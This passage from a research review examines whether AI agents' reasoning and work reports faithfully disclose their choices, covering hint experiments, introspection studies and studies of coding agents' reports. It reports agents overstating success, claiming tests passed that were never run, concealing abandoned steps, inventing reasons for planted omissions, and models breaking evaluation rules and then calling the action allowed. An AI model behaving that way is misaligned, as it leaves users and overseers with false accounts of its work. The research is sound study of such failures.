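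A model that switches to a hinted answer might also have given that answer without the hint. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a hint. They found that a hint adds a roughly constant amount, on average, to the log-odds of the hinted answer, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). If a model picks option C 10% of the time without a hint, and a hint for C adds 1 to the log-odds, the model then picks C about 23% of the time. More than two-fifths of those answers would have been C anyway, so the model may sometimes be right to leave the hint out of its explanation. The shift also appeared when the hint came from the user's dog and when the prompt said that the source was never correct, so a hint can influence an answer even when the model wouldn't offer it as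 a reason.

### Putting words in the reasoning

A planted hint is part of the question, so a model might reasonably treat it as somebody else's opinion. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, instead placed text inside the model's reasoning. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein normally appeared more than 99% of the time. They then started the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave him out, and let it continue from there. One version of the sentence included a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups misused his name, and an extreme version expressed hatred of humans.

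The models mostly obeyed, and the expected item now appeared in 7% to 44% of responses across 50 such lists, depending on the model and the sentence. The researchers then asked the models why it was missing, and counted an answer as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Disclosed the extreme reason (%) | Disclosed the plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
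| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |

In most of the other replies, the models made up a respectable explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. In one of the honest replies, the model described the instruction in its private thinking, so it still had access to the text in at least that run.

The results for plausible reasons are a better guide to assumption logs, because an agent has little cause to hide a choice of token format. But the disclosure rates may be too low, because the researchers planned to ask the question only when the item was missing, yet their results cover every run with an insertion. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its plausible-reason runs. If none of those runs counted as disclosure, its disclosure rate for the lists that changed would be about 63%.

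Inserted text isn't quite the same as a model's own reasoning, either. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that models often ignored inserted hints, or wrote "Wait" and returned to their previous line of thought. The researchers had to rewrite the hints in the model's own style and temporarily block words like "Wait" before it would engage with them. Hao and colleagues inserted their sentence at the beginning, when there was no earlier line of thought to return to.

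They left out closed models because the public can't see those models' thinking tokens. If Dhoot and colleagues had only summaries of the reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the summariser may have omitted some of the missing mentions.

### Answers that come before their explanations

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether the answer was already settled before the model began writing the explanation. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning before the first sentence and after each later one, and made it answer immediately each time. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens, or word fragments.

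One task was choosing a tool from a fixed set, which agents do all the time. For all three models tested, the answer almost never changed during the reasoning. If agents choose libraries and file formats in the same way, their reasoning about such a choice mostly comes after the choice is made. The stated reason may still be true, because the model may have written down the consideration that favoured the tool. The reasoning may also have been a useful check, even if it left the answer unchanged. The experiment shows when the answer settled, but identifying the cause requires other evidence.

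Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for that evidence inside the models. They replaced the internal states at the positions of the reasoning text with states from a run that had no reasoning, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They compared this drop with the drop from making the same replacement at random positions. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1. The highest average for any model was 0.12, and Qwen3-4B scored zero.

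Qwen3-4B's written reasoning may influence its answers even when the score is zero. Datta and colleagues saw the same model change its answer while reasoning in about a third of queries, although on different tasks. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues explain that the score can miss this influence because a model may read its reasoning early on and copy what it needs to other positions, where the replacement no longer affects it. They also found higher scores on arithmetic problems that needed several steps, which fits the result with the harder hints.

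### Does silence make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the conclusion many people draw from the hint experiments, arguing that the mention test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result. On three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that left out the hint. One replaces all of it with "..." and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget a single step and checks whether that changes the answer it gives without reasoning. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the rejected explanations counted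 as faithful under the forgetting test on every task and with every hint. The two tests often gave different results. Gemma-3-4B, for example, did relatively well on the deletion test and poorly on the forgetting test.

They also measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the written steps. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer for a given pair of texts. Then, on average over many questions:

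direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

To measure the indirect effect, researchers give the model the question without the hint, followed by reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If this makes the hinted answer more likely, the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning had shifted towards the professor's answer without ever mentioning him.

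A last test asks whether a mention turns up if the model gets more attempts. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k samples includes at least one mention is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava see that as a sign of incompleteness, since the model could evidently report the hint and sometimes just didn't. The figure is less impressive than it looks. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its samples on every question would already reach 0.89 with 16 attempts. For hints hidden in data tags or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely helped the small models.

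The researchers acknowledge that their model detected mentions poorly, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, but their conclusions held when they kept only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. Young notes that in the Anthropic study, reasoning that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did, which is some evidence that explanations don't leave out hints for lack of space.

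The methods in this dispute answer different questions, which accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mention test | Whether the reasoning names a known influence | Whether the steps it does contain affected the answer |
| Inserted reasoning | Whether text in the trace changes the answer, and whether the model later admits it | Whether models treat their own reasoning the same way |
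| Forced early answers | When the answer stops changing | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Deleting the reasoning | Whether the answer depends on the text | What the text leaves out |
| Forgetting a step | Whether the answer depends on what that step says | What the text leaves out |
| Direct and indirect effects | How much of a hint's influence passes through the text | Whether a reader could recognise it there |

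Zaman and Srivastava's reply is a strong argument that a model's reasoning is not pure invention. It is less helpful for judging an assumption log, which should include every assumption that matters. The mention test resembles a recall test with only one item on the reference list. If an agent's reasoning is consistent with MD5 throughout but never names it, the reasoning may be faithful by several of these measures, but the user still won't learn about MD5. The user also gets only one log rather than sixteen.

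### Do models know themselves better than others do?

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. In other experiments, outsiders who only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the people in it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with general theories of what usually causes it, which an observer could apply just as well.

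The standard test of introspection in language models now compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it from the same record of that behaviour. The first model has to do better to show introspection, because it may predict correctly just by knowing how models like it tend to behave.

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) found that a model can have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character it would write, and trained another to make the same predictions from the first model's record. The first model usually predicted itself better. When further training changed its behaviour, its predictions shifted in the same direction. The advantage held on simple tasks but disappeared on more complex ones. It was also an advantage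 in predicting behaviour, which a model can do without knowing the cause. For example, an agent could correctly predict that it would use MD5 without knowing that this was a habit and not a requirement.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no advantage. They measured the probabilities that 21 open models assigned to various sentences and words, then asked the models about them directly. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The two results may be compatible, since only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior.

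In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic recorded the pattern of a model's internal activity associated with a concept, added that pattern to the model during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when none had been injected. It often detected the injection before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

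Another of his experiments is closer to an assumption log. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word a mistake. When he also added the matching pattern to its earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. This shows a form of self-knowledge, because the model's account of its intentions drew on its internal states, but the account was confident and wrong when the state had been planted.

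Later studies suggest that training affects how well a model can tell what shaped its answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught models to describe their own workings, including which parts of a prompt had influenced an answer. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

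*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that Anthropic's Claude Opus gave from the transcripts. Each case included a hint, which caused the answer half the time. Without special training, the models almost never attributed their answers to the hint. When the hint was designed to make the model agree with the user, Opus attributed the answer to it nearly every time, which was no more accurate because either habit is right in about half the cases. After training in explaining its behaviour, a large model matched Opus, but a small one didn't improve. These results give little reason to assume that an untrained model can explain its answers better than an outsider can.

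### From hints to assumptions

None of these experiments measured the recall of an assumption log. Researchers can easily remove a hint they added and see what changes, but an assumption is often a default from training that doesn't correspond to any sentence in the prompt. Applying the results to assumption logs is therefore an inference, with stronger support for some assumptions than for others.

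The comparison with planted hints is strongest when something in the agent's surroundings suggested the choice. If another file in the project already hashes passwords with MD5 and the agent does the same, that file works much like a planted hint. The agent could plausibly mention its influence anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths of the time, depending on the model and the kind of hint. The same applies to a file name that looks current, or a figure on a web page the agent has just read.

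Defaults are harder to judge. In one respect they should be easier to miss than hints, because the agent can't find them by rereading the request. But there is some evidence that models can describe habits they picked up in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling them it was insecure, and the models later described their code as insecure. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give particular weights to the features of a flat or a loan, and the models could report those weights fairly accurately. In both cases, the researchers had installed the habit and knew what to ask about, whereas an agent writing an assumption log has to think of the question itself.

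A log also has some advantages over the reasoning in a hint experiment. The agent writes a log in answer to a direct request, whereas most hint experiments count what the model mentions unprompted. The agent mainly needs to list what it assumed, which it can often recover from the finished work even if it can't say why. Choices that take some working out, such as deducing a company's financial year from the dates in a spreadsheet, are also more likely to appear in the reasoning than a choice like MD5, which the agent can make without writing anything about it.

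The reason given for each choice, which has its own field in Wu's format, is probably the least reliable part of such a log. If the agent writes that it used MD5 to match an existing database, the user may decide to keep MD5. Given the experiments, the user can't be sure that this was the agent's reason, but can check whether the database exists and uses MD5.

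## What agents leave out of reports on their own work

Many users read little of an agent's work beyond its final report. After the first four stages, from noticing a choice to keeping a record of it, the agent still has to put the assumption in that report, or in a separate log, for these users to see it.

The studies below mostly compare agents' final reports with the action log or the finished work. They measure what agents report about their actions and results, not how many assumptions they mention. Actions are easier to study than assumptions because the harness records every action.

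### One action in eleven

For the 5,851 coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a model split each final report into separate claims, such as "I edited the config file". The researchers' software then matched each claim to at most one tool call, which gave a measure of omission:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)

Omission is the share of an agent's actions that its report doesn't mention, or one minus recall measured over actions instead of assumptions. In the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, so reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

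A second test measured how much of the work a reader could reconstruct. The researchers gave a model only the final report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the number of each type with the log:

F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions in the log)

A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The average was 0.20 and the median 0.14.

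Both figures largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, four claims cover at most 4/59, or 6.8%, of the actions in such a session. A reader who correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, which is close to the median score.

Leaving out routine actions isn't a fault. An agent that opened twelve files while looking for the login code has no reason to name them all, and a report that covered all 59 actions would just repeat the log. But the formula gives a forced push, which can overwrite a colleague's work, the same weight as opening a file, so it can't show whether agents leave out the actions that matter. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

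About 63% of the claims in the study described an action, 32% an outcome such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% something the agent had not done. None of these categories covers assumptions, such as "I assumed that sessions last an hour", so the study doesn't measure how often agents volunteer them. But a typical report contains only about four claims, which leaves little room for assumptions.

### Drift towards the plan

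Agents often state a plan before they start, and the researchers tested whether final reports resemble the plan more than the work. They sorted the steps in the plan, the log and the report into the same six types, then calculated two figures:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / planned steps

drift = LCS(report, plan) / reported steps − LCS(report, log) / reported steps

LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that appear in two lists in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps are in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so drift is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

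On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift towards the plan was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan than to the log. But drift increased as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The median was negative when agents followed their plans exactly, meaning that the report was closer to the log, while reports tended to resemble the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

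Some of this pattern follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and drift can't rise above zero. More generally, the maximum drift is divergence × planned steps / reported steps, which grows as the agent departs from its plan. The positive values at high divergence are better evidence, because the formulas don't guarantee them. Even those values could include errors, because the researchers sorted plans and reports by their wording but log entries by the tool used. An agent that planned to "check the tests", read the test files and then reported having checked them could register as drifting if the software counted "check" as running a command.

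If the drift is real, it matters for assumptions. An agent often leaves its plan because something unexpected happened, such as a library failing to install, and it then has to choose a replacement. A report that follows the original plan would leave out that choice. Departing from the plan isn't itself a bad sign, since it was unrelated to whether the developer later had to correct the code.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

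A final report can also describe things that never happened. In one of the 5,851 sessions, an agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. Another agent reported opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but the log contains no command that would have opened one. The study gives no reliable rate for such claims, because the model that judged them often disagreed with a human annotator.

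For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 episodes from 20,574 real coding sessions. In each episode, a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes, usually by announcing success too early. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per message fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Agents corrected the problem unprompted in only 3.0% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. That figure is low partly because errors that agents fixed before a developer objected usually wouldn't have counted as episodes.

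Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 of these misreporting annotations. They kept the cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 such claims with the records of the work and arrived at four categories, which overlap slightly.

| Category | Share of claims (%) | Example |
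|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3 | The agent reported that all changes were in place, but part of the page still had the old text boxes |
| Misreported observation | 13.3 | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when the folder contained ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4 | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3 | The agent said a fix was already in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

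In one case of overstated success, a user wanted a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode to start without hanging. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested its startup with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and wouldn't hang. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the result with the mock client and said that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

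The agent had assumed that OpenCode would behave like the stand-in. Agents made assumptions in other cases too. One raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. It assumed that the page used the default, but the page requested 100 results every time. Another reported that its fix was live and healthy because it assumed that a successful health check applied to the new version, when it applied to the old one. In each case, the user could have learned what to check from one entry in an assumption log. Yang and colleagues didn't classify claims by the assumptions behind them, so the share of overstatements that come from such assumptions is unknown.

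The shares in the table cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers annotated a separate sample of 435 work reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57. They counted claims that went beyond what the records establish as well as claims the records contradict, so some may have been true. In the cases that users had challenged, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

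### Catching false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the record of the work that came before it, picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the record. The four categories guide what it looks for. They compared FaithDetector with a baseline that gave the same model the same records but only asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

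The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The published percentages work out to 484 unfaithful claims, or about one in five, and to these results:

| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Missed | False alarms | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 | 87.0 | 90.9 |
| Baseline | 289 | 195 | 78 | 59.7 | 78.7 |

FaithDetector's F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.1%, compared with 80.4% for the baseline. The baseline, a strong model with a general instruction, missed two in five unfaithful claims, many of which it could catch when told what to look for. The true recall may be lower, because the researchers' annotations may share errors with the detector and the count omits claims that nobody extracted from the reports.

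A detector like this checks only the claims an agent made, so it measures something close to precision. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. In one case, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. A faithful correction would list the six finished places and say that the seventh was missed. The agent could also avoid the error by withdrawing the whole claim, but then the user would learn nothing about the six. Rewarding agents only for the precision of their assumption logs would encourage the same kind of omission.

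### Why the estimates differ so much

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a rate much lower than 37%. They examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and judged that the description clearly mismatched the code in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

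Much of the difference comes from the methods. Gong and colleagues used a score that combines three signs: whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether files of the types it mentions were changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. The score can flag a description that mentions new tests when no test file changed, but it can't detect whether a fix works. It caught only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Yang and colleagues examined each claim separately, and with nearly six claims per report, a report has several chances to contain an unfaithful one.

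Gong and colleagues also separated overstatement from omission when they sorted by hand 432 descriptions that partly or clearly mismatched the code. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote only generic or placeholder text. Claims of changes that didn't exist made up 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's mismatches, while understated changes made up 52.8% of Cursor's, though Cursor's sample was much smaller. A check for false claims would therefore suit some agents better than others.

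Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a clear mismatch and 80.0% of the rest. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Reviewers may be responding to the mismatches or to the problems that come with them.

### Asking directly about broken rules

One obvious remedy is to ask the agent whether it did anything it shouldn't have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this in tests of models' hacking skills, in which each task has rules about what the model may do, and published the results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that all five models tried to break the rules in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). These are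 minimum figures because the automated monitor may have missed some violations.

When AISI asked the models about these runs, they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. AISI notes that this may be a genuine misunderstanding, and it uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

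An agent may take a prohibited action because it assumes the action is allowed. If a user later asks whether it did anything prohibited, it may well say no, because it relies on the same judgment that led it to act. Similarly, an agent asked to list its "questionable" assumptions could leave out any it considered safe. If the user instead asks which systems the agent accessed, the user can judge whether that access was allowed, although the agent could still answer incorrectly.

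The models in these tests had explicit rules to compare their actions with, but an agent listing its assumptions often doesn't. It may also have no reasoning trace to consult. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced none in 87% of the rule-breaking cases.

### Honest omission, concealment and false statement

The same gap in a report can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on what the agent knew and what the report implies. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, set out definitions that separate these cases. They count a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome, and they make no claim about what the model intended. Within that, they distinguish three types:

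- Falsification is an explicit false claim that the record contradicts.
- Equivocation is evasive wording that plays down or diverts attention from a problem the agent had already observed.
- Concealment is leaving out an important fact the agent already knew, in a report that implies completeness or should have disclosed it.

One of their examples is an agent that should import ten files but succeeds with only eight. The other rows below extend it.

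| What the agent reports | What it knew | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "All ten files were imported" | Two imports failed | Falsification |
| "The import went smoothly apart from minor formatting issues" | Two imports failed | Equivocation |
| "The import task is complete", followed by eight file names | Two imports failed | Concealment |
| "Eight files were imported; two failed" | Two imports failed | Honest disclosure |
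| The same disclosure, without saying that it opened each file first | It had opened them all | Honest omission |
| "All ten files were imported" | The import tool had wrongly reported success, and the agent had no reason to doubt it | Honest error |

Zhang and colleagues apply the falsification label first, then equivocation, then concealment. The claim that all ten files were imported therefore counts only as falsification, even though it also hides the two failures. A tool result that arrives after a statement can show that the statement was wrong, but not that the agent knew this at the time.

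One study tested nine models on 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated apps, each with a pressure that might lead to a misleading report, such as an instruction from someone in authority or a corrupted file. The share of judged runs that counted as deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models tested. Because the pressure was deliberate, these rates don't show how often agents mislead users in ordinary work.

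Across the nine models, 414 deceptive runs received a definite type. Of these, 343 involved falsification, 69 concealment and two equivocation. Falsification is easier to establish because it needs only a claim and a record that contradicts it. Concealment also requires evidence that the agent already knew the missing fact. This difference and the order of the labels probably make concealment look rarer than it is.

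In one case of concealment, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to update a shared Spotify playlist with changes friends had suggested. The agent added songs but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future use. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Every statement about the additions could be true, so a reader would notice the missing removals only by comparing the report with the original request.

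A log can misrepresent an agent's assumptions through honest omission, concealment or a false statement. If an agent uses MD5 to hash passwords out of habit, without considering an alternative, leaving it out of the log is an honest omission, however much harm it does. If the agent notes in its reasoning that MD5 is unsafe for a public website, then leaves it out of a log that it says contains every important choice, that is concealment. If the agent writes in the log that the code uses bcrypt, that is a false statement. Only the reasoning trace might distinguish the first two cases. Training an agent to be more honest wouldn't prevent honest omissions.

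### From actions to assumptions

Some of an agent's claims are easy to check against its action log. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, the user can search the log for the command. The user can't check an assumption such as "the owner of the site won't mind MD5" this way, because no command corresponds to it.

Once somebody has named an assumption, the log can sometimes show whether the agent checked it. Suppose an agent assumed a spreadsheet was the current version. The log could show whether the agent looked for newer files or checked the date. If it did neither, the assumption may still be correct, but the user knows the agent never tested it. Checking the log works for many assumptions about the state of the world, but less well for assumptions about what the user wants, unless the agent asked them.

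The figure of one action in eleven can't be converted into a recall figure for assumptions. An agent could write the whole login system in a single action, with all five of its assumptions. A report that mentioned creating the file would fully cover that action but name none of the five. Dozens of the actions a report omits might also involve no consequential assumption.

The 37% rate doesn't apply to assumption lists either. It comes from reports in which agents mostly describe what they achieved, and Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward completed work more than honest reporting. An agent asked to list its assumptions has to describe possible weaknesses instead, so it may make a different kind of error, such as listing many harmless assumptions and leaving out the serious one.

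Tang and colleagues' data do include some wrong assumptions. In 27.0% of their episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those the request had left an important gap. That comes to about 1,900 episodes. In one, a developer asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls instead of numbered pages. The developer could see that mistake on the screen. The study counts only problems that developers raised, so an assumption like using MD5 would appear only if someone happened to look at the code.

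## Ways to improve the agent's own record

A developer who never opens the login code depends on the agent to mention that it used MD5. Developers and researchers can make this more likely by wording the request better, having the agent write entries earlier, tying entries to evidence, or training the agent to report honestly. Each method affects only some of the stages between the agent making a choice and the user learning of it, so the list can still omit many assumptions even when a method works. Only the evidence on wording comes from assumption lists, while the rest comes from reports about progress, missing data, mistakes and hidden instructions.

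### Asking for each choice and an alternative

The simplest prompt is an open one, such as "list the assumptions you made". Wu compared this kind of prompt with a two-part one that gives the model the original request and the finished code, and tells it to act as an engineer auditing that code. The model first lists every design decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. It then turns the results into structured records.

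Requiring the agent to name an alternative is meant to help at the first stage, noticing the choice, because an agent that wrote MD5 out of habit must then look for something to compare it with. The record format helps at the third stage, writing the choice down, because each decision gets its own entry.

Wu scored the lists by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

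F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a list can't score well just by being very long or very cautious. The login log described earlier, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, has an F1 of 0.67. In a preliminary test on 30 programming tasks, four ways of asking gave these results:

| What the prompt asked for | F1 |
|---|---|
| Questions the model would ask before coding | 0.37 |
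| An open list of assumptions | 0.41 |
| Reasoning first, then a list | 0.56 |
| Each decision with an alternative, then records | 0.59 |

Clarifying questions did worst because they were about what might matter, whereas the score depends on what the code does. Reasoning first seems to account for most of the improvement over the open request (0.15 of the 0.18). The full prompt adds only the remaining 0.03, so this test is weak evidence that naming alternatives helps in itself.

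The comparison may also favour the full prompt, because GPT-4o used the same prompt to produce the reference lists. An assumption the prompt tends to miss would also be missing from those lists.

An agent could run this kind of audit on its own files at the end of a task, but the audit would find only choices that left a visible trace. In one of Wu's examples of errors, a model missed in-memory storage because the only sign of it was a line creating an empty dictionary. In another, a model reported an expiry time that the code didn't contain. Wu suggests requiring evidence in the code before the model proposes a security assumption, which would remove invented entries but wouldn't find missing ones.

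### Known when asked, missing from the report

An agent may leave information it has out of its reports. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 37 coding tasks. A model read the full record of each run and picked out facts about the state of the work, such as failures, decisions and risks. It counted assumptions among the most important facts, but the study gives no separate figure for them. The researchers turned the facts into 4,799 questions, on which a copy of the agent's session scored 93.6%. A second model scored 92.7% when it could read the whole record and 52.0% when it could read only the agent's reports.

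In one task, the agent found that a password change could cause a server error on the user's other device, when the site should have logged the user out. This happened only with certain custom user models. The agent never mentioned that condition in its progress reports.

Most of this loss happens at the fifth stage, the final report. The agents' high score is weak evidence that they notice things unprompted, because each question names what to look for. A broader question didn't close the gap. Every run ended with an instruction to assess the remaining risk, but afterwards the reports for the 30 tasks with working fixes still scored 34.8 points below the full record.

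Xu and colleagues then added summaries to the reports and measured how many facts a reader could recover that weren't otherwise inferable.

| Summary added to the reports | Facts recovered (%) | Median length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | – |
| General | 3.1 | 1,573 |
| Structured | 28.1 | 3,184 |
| Aimed at commonly missing categories, short | 11.0 | 1,461 |
| Aimed at commonly missing categories, long | 60.2 | 5,694 |

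Naming the categories and allowing extra space both helped. At about the length of the general summary, the targeted summary recovered 11.0% of these facts. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote whole reports at roughly their original length. Targeted and general rewrites both beat the originals by about eight points, with no detectable difference between them.

A short mention is often not enough. Two human annotators judged that more than half of the lost information concerned facts the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding another bare mention made no measurable difference, while adding evidence from the run raised the score by 18.9 points. Some of that gain is artificial, because the researchers used the expected answers to choose the evidence. Still, an entry that names MD5 and the function that uses it would help the user more than one that reads "chose a hashing method".

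### Writing entries early or late

An agent can write each entry when it makes the choice, or write the whole list at the end. Saving entries to a file along the way protects against loss at the fourth stage, but the entries can go out of date, for example if the agent later replaces MD5 with bcrypt. At the end, the agent can see which choices are still in place, but it may have lost the reasoning behind them.

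Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue for writing the record early. They imagine two runs in which an agent checks the same database component, once because it is working through a list and once because it has seen a particular error code. The commands and results are identical, so nobody could later tell from them why the agent ran the check. This is a sound argument for recording reasons early, although an early explanation can be just as wrong as a late one.

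None of the studies described here keeps the agent and the work the same and changes only when the record is written. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested a record that a model writes together with its final answer, and leaves open whether a record requested afterwards would differ.

Rocchia gave 100 synthetic logs of an agent's work to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each, the agent had run a narrow query and then a broader one whose results never arrived, and the user asked something that only the broader query could answer. One version of the prompt asked for an answer plus a record with a section where the model had to list unresolved items or state that there were none. A control version asked for a record of findings only.

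The record mentioned the missing results in 29 of the 100 logs, compared with 5 for the control. A second run gave 30 and 6. In about 70 logs, the model wrote that nothing was unresolved. But when asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for every log that Rocchia checked.

The record also added nothing to the answer it came with. In the second run, all 30 records that mentioned the missing results came with answers that mentioned them too, and none of the 70 answers that left them out had a record that mentioned them. Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" helped more, reducing the number of answers that omitted the problem from 73 to 9, although most answers still gave the old figure with a caveat.

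This result comes from one model in one scenario, and the model was describing a log it had been given, not work it had done. Rocchia also designed the record format, and the format's instructions were about nine times as long as the control's. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt a log that an agent attaches to its final answer, especially a closing line such as "no other assumptions". Rocchia recommends checking any such line against something observable, such as a query with no result in the action log, or marking it as the model's own claim.

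Xu and colleagues' study suggests that late writing is less of a problem while the agent's history is intact. By the last checkpoint, the reports lacked an average of 22.3 of the extracted facts, 18.9 of them from earlier turns, but the agents could still answer most questions about their work. On this evidence, a reasonable compromise is to record choices as the agent notices them and audit the finished work for the rest. None of these studies measured the combination.

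### Tying the record to evidence

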